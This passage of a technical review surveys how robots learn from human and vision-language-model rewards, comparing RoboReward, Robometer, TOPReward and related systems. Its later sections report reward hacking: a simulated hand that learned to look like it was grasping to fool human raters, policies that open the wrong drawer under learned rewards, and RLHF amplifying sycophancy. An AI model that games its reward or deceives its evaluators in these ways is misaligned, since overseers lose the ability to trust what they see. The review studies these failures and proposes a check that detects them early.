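None of these studies gives a rate of human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed their 10 percent error rate rather than measuring it. On the robot tasks, except the one with the four-legged robot, they found that a human answer was between half as useful as an error-free answer and equally useful. This estimate is rough because they trained only one robot per task on human answers. For video games, they suggest that mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours may have made human answers less useful. Cabi and colleagues report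 high agreement on the order of frames but give no figure. Torne and colleagues show that separate questions lead to better policies, but not that people agree more when answering them.

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake, for instance because a camera angle makes a failed grasp look successful.

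In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe detailed human labelling as costly, subjective and hard to scale, especially for long tasks that people can do in several ways. They note that a common compromise is for people to mark a few important frames and let a program fill in the rest, as SARM does. Another is to have a vision-language model give the preferences.

### When is a yes or no enough?

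A goal query works well when one image shows whether the task is complete and people agree on what counts as complete. The mug on the coaster, the book on the shelf and the cloth over the box all meet these conditions. A comparison would be needlessly indirect for such tasks, since the person can tell from each image whether the task is complete.

Goal classifiers don't work when it matters how the robot does the task. Lee and colleagues point out that they capture what a goal state is, but not how to reach it. The toast looks the same on the plate whether the robot used the spatula or its gripper. In another of their tests, a simulated two-legged robot got the highest possible score from a hand-written walking reward while using only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

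A person could instead watch the whole attempt and answer "yes" only if the robot also did the task in the right way. Torne and colleagues found this difficult for setting a table, which has several steps. There are too few perfect attempts to learn from, but if imperfect attempts also count, the robot learns their faults. In the researchers' tests, policies trained this way put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

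The other formats have limits too. Cabi and colleagues write that sketches are hard to draw when speed matters or when movements repeat, as in walking, because no frame is clearly further along than another. People can mark stage boundaries only in tasks with recognizable stages, and the SARM team discarded any recording that didn't contain the full sequence of stages.

Some tasks need more than one kind of question. For example, a mug's owner may want a robot to push it onto a coaster without damaging the handle. When answering a goal query, the owner can confirm that the mug is on the coaster and may notice a chip, but only after the damage is done. When comparing two pushes, the owner can choose the gentler one before anything breaks.

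## Can a vision-language model answer in the person's place?

To answer a goal query, a person has to look at an image and know what the task is. A vision-language model (VLM) can be given the robot's camera image and a sentence describing the task, such as "push the mug onto the coaster". If its answers are good enough, the robot can get a judgment on every attempt, at any hour, instead of limiting how often it asks.

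Researchers have used vision-language models (VLMs) in three ways. Some take a VLM as it is and turn its output into a reward. Others have it compare images, then train a smaller reward model on the comparisons. In most of the work from 2026, researchers train the VLM itself on robot videos.

### Using a VLM as it is

The oldest variant doesn't involve a question at all. CLIP is a pair of networks that learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. If $\phi(o)$ is the embedding of the robot's image and $\psi(l)$ that of the instruction, the reward is their cosine similarity:

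$$r(o) = \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\psi(l)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(l)\rVert}$$

According to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), rewards of this kind are often noisy and depend heavily on how the instruction is worded and on whether the robot's images resemble the VLM's training data. An image of a mug beside a coaster shows both objects named in the instruction, so it may match almost as well as an image of a mug on top of one.

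Another option is to ask the VLM for a number that measures how complete the task is. Generative Value Learning (GVL) does this for each frame of a video, showing the frames in shuffled order. This works fairly well with some proprietary models and badly with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspect that open models understand the videos well enough but are poor at writing numbers.

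TOPReward avoids numbers by using a quantity that every language model computes anyway, the probability of each possible next word. The prompt contains the video so far, a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The reward at time $t$ is

$$r_t = \log p(\text{“True”} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. They also tried the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They suspect that an apple in the picture makes the word "apple" likely even if nobody has peeled it.

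The reward depends on the instruction. For 150 videos of successful attempts, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction for another task. These values correspond to probabilities of about 19 and 0.6 percent. Since every attempt succeeded, 19 percent is far too low an estimate of success, and a threshold of 50 percent would probably reject many of these videos.

On 497 successful videos, TOPReward's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with frame order, compared with 0.32 for GVL using the same open model, Qwen3-VL. Progress in successful videos mostly rises with time, so a score that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on this test. In a harder test that included 129 failures, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 94 percent of the time. For that test, however, Chen and colleagues combined several prompts and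 rescaled the results using the average over all the attempts, so a robot would need a batch of attempts to score any of them the same way.

Prompt format also matters. Putting the same question in a chat format lowered Qwen3-VL's frame-order correlation from 0.945 to 0.500.

On a real arm, they used TOPReward to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each part of 50 demonstrations. The weight of a step is

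$$w_t = \min\left(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\ 2\right)$$

The weight is 1.49 if the reward rises by 2 and 0.67 if it falls by 2. Weighting this way improved the result on all six tasks, by 0.7 to 3 points out of 10, compared with equal weights. Each task had ten attempts, so the improvement across all six is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

### Learning from a VLM's comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on people's choices between two clips. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, kept this method but had a VLM make the choices:

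1. The robot practises, and the program stores its camera images.
2. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of images. The VLM describes each one and compares how well they achieve the goal.
3. A second prompt asks the VLM to turn its description into a choice: the first image, the second or no clear difference. The program discards pairs without a clear difference.
4. A small reward model trains on the choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the program recalculates the rewards for all earlier steps.

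The VLM judges only the sampled pairs, while the small network scores every step. The prompts are the same for all tasks except for one description of the goal, such as "minimize the distance between the cube and the hole".

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks with the VLMs Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V. It did better on every task than CLIP similarity, which solved only the easiest one, balancing a pole on a cart. It also did better than asking the VLM to score single images from 0 to 1. For opening a drawer, the VLM apparently gave most images a 0, and a reward model trained on these scores learned to return 0 everywhere. Comparisons avoid this problem because the VLM can still rank two failures.

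On six of the seven tasks, the VLM's choices worked at least as well as choices computed from the true reward. They worked better for sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-written reward also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

The tests were favourable in some ways. In three tasks the team made the robot arm invisible, which is easy in a simulator, so that the VLM could focus on the object. The policies also received the state of the scene instead of images. The VLM still made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress. This weakness is serious on real robots. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the last frames of two attempts of different quality, and it picked the better attempt 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

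### Why score progress instead of success?

The alternative is to train a VLM on robot videos. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first tested which kind of score such a model should learn. On three simulated tasks, they trained a VLM to watch a whole attempt and return a yes or no for success, a progress value between 0 and 1, or a progress score from 1 to 5. The simulator supplied the correct labels.

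Each model then provided the reward for DSRL, an algorithm that leaves an existing policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it so that it acts well. DSRL learned almost as fast with either learned progress score as with the true success signal, but much more slowly with the learned yes-or-no score.

All these rewards came at the end of an attempt, so the progress score's advantage didn't come from guiding the robot along the way. A yes-or-no reward also contained enough information for these tasks, because the true one worked well. The most likely explanation is that mistakes do less damage on a graded scale. If the model underrates a finished task by one level, the attempt gets a 4 and still ranks above one with a 2. A yes-or-no model that underrates a finished task gives it the same reward as an attempt that never touched the object. Lee and colleagues conclude that a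 useful progress score is easier to learn, but they don't isolate the reason.

They chose the five-level score because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one:

| Score | State at the end of the attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change towards the goal |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
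| 4 | Only one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | All requirements are met |

### Making failures out of successes

A model that learns these scores needs examples of every level. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories, consists almost entirely of successes. Lee and colleagues turned some of these into failures in two ways.

Changing the instruction can turn a video of a success into an example of partial success or failure. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Language models generated such instructions, and a VLM filtered out those that didn't fit the video or the intended score. This is the reverse of hindsight experience replay, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal.

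They also kept the instruction and cut the video off early, midway or late in the task. Natural failures came from RoboArena, a set of real robot evaluations in which people scored each attempt.

The result was 45,072 training examples. The test set contains 2,831 other examples, covers 14 types of robot, and shares no task descriptions with the training set. A person checked every test example and removed those whose score didn't match the video.

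Lee and colleagues then tested 22 models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL that they had trained on their data, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average distance from the correct score for some of the models, so lower is better:

| Model | Whole test | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
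| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without the training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

If all five scores were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 levels on average. The better models have much smaller errors, but an average error of two-thirds of a level is still large when only one level separates a near miss from a success. The general models in the table date from 2025, and newer versions may do better.

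Errors also varied widely between robots and scenes. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error but was off by 1.39 on videos of a particular two-armed robot. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one set of videos to 1.37 on another.

Removing the artificial failures from training raised the 4B model's overall error from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the error hardly changed, going from 0.806 to 0.797. Most of the test set comes from the same procedure as the artificial training examples, so the overall improvement from training on them partly shows that the model learned to recognize this kind of failure. But RoboArena covers only one type of robot, so it can't show whether artificial failures help with natural ones on other robots.

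### RoboReward on a real robot

Lee and colleagues then used DSRL to improve an existing policy on a real arm. In one task, the arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel, and in the other it had to open a drawer. At the end of each attempt, the reward came from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about the physical world. The success rates over 20 attempts, in percent, were:

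| Source of the reward | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

Each training run had 6,000 steps and at most 70 steps per attempt, so RoboReward replaced at least 86 human answers per run. Chance is unlikely to explain its advantage over the Gemini model on the monkey task. The difference between RoboReward and the person is less certain, because if the two policies were equally good, their 25 combined successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 19 percent of the time.

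On the robot, reward models with lower test error led to better policies. The same was generally true in simulation, where the correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

### Robometer: progress, success and comparisons together

RoboReward gives one score per attempt. A robot that needs feedback during the attempt needs a score for every frame. Elapsed time can provide the training labels for successful demonstrations, but not for failed attempts, because a robot may lift a cup, drop it and try again.

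Liang and colleagues get around this by using most failures only in comparisons. Nobody has to decide how much progress a failed attempt made, only that a successful one was better. Their model, Robometer, starts from the 4B version of Qwen3-VL and receives an instruction with one or two videos. It has three outputs:

- Progress: a value between 0 and 1 for each frame of the first video. For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$.
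- Success: the probability, for each frame of the first video, that the task is complete.
- Comparison: the probability that the first video does the task better than the second.

Training minimizes the sum of the three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{comparison}}$$

The robot's reward comes from the progress output. Comparisons affect this reward indirectly, because all three outputs share the same large network. To learn which attempt is better, that network has to represent what distinguishes success from failure, and the progress output can use that information too.

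The pairs of videos come from three sources. Some show a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different partial scores. Others show two different tasks but come with the instruction for only one, and the video of the other task has a progress target of 0. The rest pair a demonstration with a copy that runs partly backwards, as in ReWiND. During training, every video has eight frames, so the network can't use length as a clue to quality.

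The training data, RBM-1M, contain just over a million videos of people and of 21 types of robot. Liang and colleagues tested the model on new videos from three universities and left out parts of the training to see what each contributed:

| Training | Frame-order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
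| Comparisons added, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The third column measures how well failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task are ranked, where 1 is a perfect order and about 0 is a random one. Comparisons alone raised this score from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the frame-order correlation hardly changed. A high frame-order correlation on successful videos, which many papers report first, is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognize failure.

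On a real arm, they used DSRL to improve a large pretrained policy for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. Robometer supplied the rewards and also decided when an attempt had succeeded. The success rates over 20 attempts, in percent, were:

| Task | Before practice | With RoboReward 4B | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table | 20 | 55 | 85 |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20 | 20 | 70 |

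RoboReward often gave the highest score for the wrong object, which ended attempts too early. Part of the gap may also exist because Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to score whole attempts, while the test also used it to provide rewards during them.

### Every team wins its own test

Wu and colleagues, also in March 2026, trained separate models for the judgments that Robometer combines in one. Their Large Reward Models are three copies of Qwen3-VL 8B trained on videos from 24 sources. One copy estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one judges whether the task is complete, and one decides which of two frames is closer to the goal. The labels come from the order of the frames.

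They used each copy as the reward for improving a policy in a simulator. The policy initially succeeded in 55.6 percent of attempts. It reached 58.9 percent with the progress reward, 57.0 with completion and 56.6 with comparisons. With the simulator's own reward, computed from exact positions, it reached 60.7. Adding the three learned rewards together gave 55.3, slightly below the starting point.

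Several of the models discussed here appear in more than one paper's tests:

| Test | TOPReward | RoboReward | Robometer | Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-order correlation (Chen and colleagues) | 0.94 | Not tested | 0.86 | Not tested |
| Frame-order correlation, new scenes (Liang and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Not tested |
| Ranking of attempts (Liang and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Not tested |
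| Policy success in percent, starting from 55.6 (Wu and colleagues) | 51.1 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 58.9 |

In each row, the best model belongs to the team that ran the test. The most striking difference is in TOPReward's frame-order correlation, which is 0.94 in one paper and 0.40 in another. The papers use different videos and different kinds of correlation. The prompt format may also have contributed, since it changed the results considerably in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

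The last row is closest to what a robot needs, because it measures policies. Two of the four rewards left the policy worse than it had been before practice. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so the 1.5-point difference between their model and Robometer could easily be due to chance.

Their results on real robots show more clearly what the extra training is worth. For each of four tasks, they recorded 60 attempts by a policy and had a VLM score the progress in each. They then trained the policy further on the recordings, repeating the best attempts, cutting others off shortly after their highest score and dropping the worst. The table shows success rates in percent over 60 attempts:

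| Task | Before | Scores from Qwen3-VL as it is | Scores from the trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3 | 31.7 | 55.0 |
| Open a drawer | 46.7 | 18.3 | 61.7 |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8.3 | 95.0 | 88.3 |

The untrained model worked very well for the tissue task but made the policy much worse at opening the drawer. With the trained model, the policy improved on every task.

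Training barely improved accuracy on the goal query, the question of whether the task is complete. The trained copy answered it correctly for 69.4 percent of test images and the untrained copy for 69.2 percent.

Wu and colleagues list more reward models that followed in 2026, including ProcVLM (May), which ties progress to the steps of a procedure; DenseReward (July), which creates artificial failures; and Dream2Reward (August), which learns from successful demonstrations.

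### Delay and cost

A VLM is large and takes time to answer. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds for a progress score and 0.34 seconds for a completion judgment. A comparison took 7.1 seconds because the model first writes a short explanation.

In simulation, the policy practised for about 768,000 steps, with one query every 10 steps. If one computer answered these 76,800 queries one at a time, progress scores would take less than 8 hours and comparisons more than 6 days. Querying every 5 steps didn't consistently produce better policies, so querying every 10 seems to lose little.

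On a real robot, the model also has to answer fast enough to keep up with the arm. Liang and colleagues' arm took 10,000 steps in about 40 minutes, or one every 0.24 seconds, which is faster than Wu and colleagues' models can answer. They stored each step first and added its reward to the replay buffer later, while the robot carried on. This works because off-policy learning doesn't need the reward immediately. RoboReward avoids most of the problem by scoring only the end of each attempt, and RL-VLM-F does so by having a small network score single steps.

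Training takes a lot of computing, but one team can train a model and share it with everyone. Robometer took about two days to train on four high-end Nvidia chips, and its weights are public. Adapting it to a new set of robot videos takes a single chip. The procedure that Lee and colleagues used to create and check artificial failures needs several model calls per example. They describe it as too slow to run while a robot learns, so they used it once to produce training data for a faster model.

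### Small details and long tasks

Zhang and colleagues write in their July 2026 survey that progress models can miss slight movements, imprecise alignment and unstable grips. Robometer's training images are 240 pixels along the shorter side. If that side covers 60 centimetres of table, each pixel covers 2.5 millimetres, and a memory card one millimetre off its slot looks correctly placed. Some failures are invisible at any resolution. Liang and colleagues point out that their model has no information about contact forces or grip firmness until the object visibly slips.

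They also tested how well Robometer detects failures in 100 attempts at seven tasks, using a score that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1. Robometer scored 0.94 for moving a banana but only 0.58 for folding a towel, where the difference between success and failure is subtler. These figures are rough because there were only about 14 attempts per task.

Long tasks cause a different problem. Eight frames spread evenly over a 200-second task are almost 29 seconds apart, so a decisive moment can fall between two of them. Liang and colleagues say this limits how well Robometer can track important past events. Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward for short tasks and leave longer ones to future work.

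More detailed instructions help. When Robometer received only "Make coffee", its progress estimate stagnated and sometimes fell. With a description of the steps, such as picking up the pod and closing the lid, the estimate rose throughout the task. For the corn and the pot, the team had a VLM split the task into two stages, and Robometer determined when the robot could move on to the second.

### What do people still do?

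With these systems, a person no longer has to answer after each attempt, but people still do much of the work that makes the answers meaningful.

Somebody has to decide where success begins in the training videos, because the person steering a robot often keeps recording after the task is complete. For each source of data, Liang and colleagues watched ten videos and marked the frame in each where the task was finished. They then set one cut-off for the whole source, typically at 80 to 95 percent of a video's length, and treated all later frames as showing the completed task. This took about two minutes per source, so the 36 sources they list needed little more than an hour, but an error in a cut-off affects every video from that source.

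People also supply the standard for measuring the models. Lee and colleagues wrote the definitions of the five scores and had a person check every test example, and human evaluators scored the natural failures from RoboArena. Even TOPReward, which needs no training, depends on people in this way. Chen and colleagues needed known successes and failures to choose the word "True", and people marked the stages of each task in their test videos. In Liang and colleagues' robot tests, a person also reset the scene after each attempt.

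Even with a vision-language model (VLM), a person still has to state the goal, and a sentence may leave out details that a person would judge correctly on seeing the result. Zhang and colleagues note that language can leave physical details of a task unspecified, especially when the task is long. In Amin and colleagues' collar test, for example, people could reject every shirt with its collar down. If a VLM did the labelling, the instruction "fold the shirt" would not be enough, and somebody would have to notice the problem and mention the collar.

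## Can a robot score well without doing the task?

Even a person who watches the robot can mistake a failure for a success. One of the simulated robots that learned from people's preferences in 2017 was a hand that had to grasp an object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 26 accounts of AI systems that found unexpected solutions. People saw the hand from only one camera angle. It learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp, but never learned the finger movements needed to hold anything.

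The account quotes the team's blog post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which says the hand "only appeared to be grasping it". The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The post gives no figures for how often people had been fooled or how well the hand grasped afterwards.

The reward model worked correctly here, since it learned which clips people preferred. The error was in the answers. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. Let $o$ be what the person sees of a rollout $\tau$, and let $B(\tau'|o)$ be the probability the person gives to each rollout $\tau'$ that could have looked like this. If $G$ is the true total reward, the rollout appears to be worth

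$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau'|o)\,G(\tau')$$

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. When the robot's hand hovers so that it hides the object, the person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the hand is holding the object, so hovering appears to be worth 0.8. A clumsy policy that tries to grasp the object in full view and succeeds 30 percent of the time appears to be worth only 0.3, so training favours hovering.

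Lang and colleagues prove that learning from even unlimited human comparisons leads to the policy that looks best to the person, provided that the same events always look the same to them. If this isn't also the best policy, people overestimate its reward more than they would the best policy's, or it gives up some true reward to make a better impression, or both. A robot that wasted time turning each grasped object towards the camera would be giving up true reward in this way.

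### Opening the wrong drawer

A large reward model can make mistakes that are just as easy to overlook. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026, a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) tested what robots learn from such models. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator measured these outcomes from the drawers' positions, which the reward models never received.

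The policy had first learned by imitation. It succeeded in 17.2 percent of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. It then practised for 5,040 attempts, and the reward at the end of each was Robometer's estimated probability of success. In a control experiment, the reward was how far the middle drawer was open, as a share of the required distance. The table shows the average changes in percentage points:

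| Reward during practice | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Measured by success alone, all four rewards worked, but with each of the learned rewards the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often. Practice alone doesn't cause this. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five runs with Robometer's success probability, while in the five control runs they changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

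Liang and colleagues used the recipe in the last row on their real arm. It penalizes the robot for every step, rewards it for predicted progress, and treats an attempt as finished once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of simulated drawer attempts, that threshold accepted 89 percent of wrong-object failures but only 73 percent of successes.

This is the same mistake Liang and colleagues had found in RoboReward, even though they trained Robometer with mismatched instructions to prevent it. To find out what Robometer had learned from those instructions, Luo and colleagues scored 3,584 recorded attempts again and changed only the instruction:

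| Instruction | Mean score if the arm opened the middle drawer | Mean score if it opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but its scores depend little on which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene, because a video of a completely different task is too easy to reject.

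### The same drawers on a real robot

The team also built a real cabinet to match the simulated one and tested the policies on a real arm without further training. The table shows the results in percent, with 120 attempts per row. Each trained row combines three policies:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| After practice with true completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |
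| After practice with Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with the Robometer reward than with the true-completion reward, with a 95 percent interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The success rates are too close to tell the two rewards apart. The tendency to choose the wrong object therefore carries over to a real arm. All the training took place in simulation, so the result does not show what would happen if the policy were trained on the real arm.

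### Why do success and failure rise together?

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard formula. Suppose training looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best solution gives each rollout the probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

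The sign $\propto$ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the reward change behaviour more.

The drawer policy's successes had a mean Robometer score of 0.64, and its wrong-object failures had 0.61. The mean over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures, in which the arm mostly achieved very little. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives:

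| Outcome | Share before, percent | Mean score | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Share × factor | Share after, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 61.9 | 29.7 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 47.8 | 23.0 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 98.5 | 47.3 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 208.1. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. In the experiment, successes reached 27.4 percent and wrong-object failures reached 25.0 percent.

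This calculation treats all attempts with the same outcome as if they had the same score. Luo and colleagues applied the formula to each of the 512 recorded attempts separately, with $\beta$ chosen to match the reward gained in training. The predicted increases were 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, while the actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 over all eight runs. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas real training also produces new ones, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

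When the reward changes behaviour only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, because its mean score of 0.61 is well above the overall mean of 0.32. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find a similar condition for language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training on human preferences makes a model agree with users more if the reward for agreeing is higher on average.

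The effect should matter most for weak policies. If a policy with the same mean scores succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and opens the wrong drawer in 1 percent, $\beta = 0.5$ would raise its wrong-object failures only to about 1.1 percent, because it has few other failures for them to replace.

### When success falls as well

In a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues started from a policy that had already practised with learned rewards. Robometer gave this policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for its successes and about 0.13 for other failures. If scores are again constant within each outcome, the formula gives these shares in percent:

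| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 16.6 | 60.4 |
| 0.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.1 | 40.5 | 58.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |

Success rises while there are low-scoring failures to replace. Once they have almost disappeared, further training replaces successes with wrong-object failures, which score higher.

Ordinary fine-tuning stayed in the early phase. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points. The late phase appeared in separate tests where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs, each leading to a different movement. In two runs with one of the learning algorithms, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

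Whether the robot's behaviour gets better or worse in the early phase depends on how much harm a wrong-object failure does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers rewards that correlate with the true reward on a starting policy's behaviour. Such a reward is "hackable" if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. If only success counts, the policy from the original drawer experiment improved, since success rose by 10.2 points. But wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, so the true reward fell if each one does more than about 0.94 times as much harm as a success does good. Harm that large is unlikely if the drawer holds socks but quite possible if it holds medicines.

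### Doesn't a more accurate reward model help?

Robometer looks accurate on the original drawer task. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85.0 percent of the time. Of the 424 failures in this comparison, however, 352 were other failures, which successes beat 91.4 percent of the time. Successes beat the 72 wrong-object failures only 53.9 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. The overall figure is the weighted average:

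$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the average would still have been 0.76.

This finding can be true despite the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it. They compared a general VLM with several versions of it saved at different stages of their training. These versions probably differed a lot in overall quality, and an average error is good at detecting such differences. Lee and colleagues also measured only success, which rose in the drawer experiment too. An average can therefore show which of two models is likely to produce more successes, but not whether the better model's remaining errors are concentrated on a failure the robot can easily repeat.

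*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a low error on training data doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the policy the robot learns. Suppose a reward model scores 998 of 1,000 recorded attempts correctly but gives the other two, both failures, a reward of 1 instead of 0. Its average error is 0.002. If the robot learns to repeat one of these failures every time, its true reward is 0 and its regret is as large as possible.

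A policy can also learn slowly from an accurate reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove for a simplified language model that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still make learning arbitrarily slow. This happens when it gives almost the same score to all the outputs the language model is likely to produce. The equivalent for a robot would be a reward model that ranks all its early attempts correctly but scores them between 0.10 and 0.11. A less accurate model that spreads the scores out can work better. The best reward model therefore depends on the starting policy, and testing reward models on recordings that don't come from that policy can be misleading.

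### Predicting the problem before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so it can serve as a warning. Luo and colleagues tested this on another simulated task, in which an arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position.

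On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other outcome. Here, a decoy stack mainly replaces a stack with the correct cube, because the arm takes whichever cube is in its preferred position. The question is therefore whether Robometer gives decoy stacks a higher score than correct ones. It preferred cubes stacked from the lower of the two positions, and with a decoy of nearly the same red, this mattered more than which cube it was. With a blue decoy, the cube itself mattered more. Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training:

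| Arrangement | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before, percent | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cube in the upper position, reddish decoy in the lower | Rise | 20 | 69 |
| The same cubes swapped | No rise | 18 | 0 |
| Correct cube in the upper position, reddish or blue decoy in the lower | No rise | 18 | 0 |

All three predictions were correct. In the second and third arrangements, success rose to 88 and 84 percent. Rewarding true success eliminated decoy stacks in every arrangement. So the same reward model can be very useful or very harmful depending on which of two cubes is closer to the camera's upper edge. A general benchmark is unlikely to reveal this.

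Before using a learned reward, the team therefore recommends running the starting policy, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies in which the team fine-tuned the whole policy, and the team made seven of the predictions before training. The test would also have given a warning for the real robot, because in the videos from before practice, wrong-object failures had a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall.

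The check took 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos. But someone has to think of the kind of failure in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to give a reliable average. The check can't be used to predict new tricks that the robot discovers during training.

### Putting the other objects back

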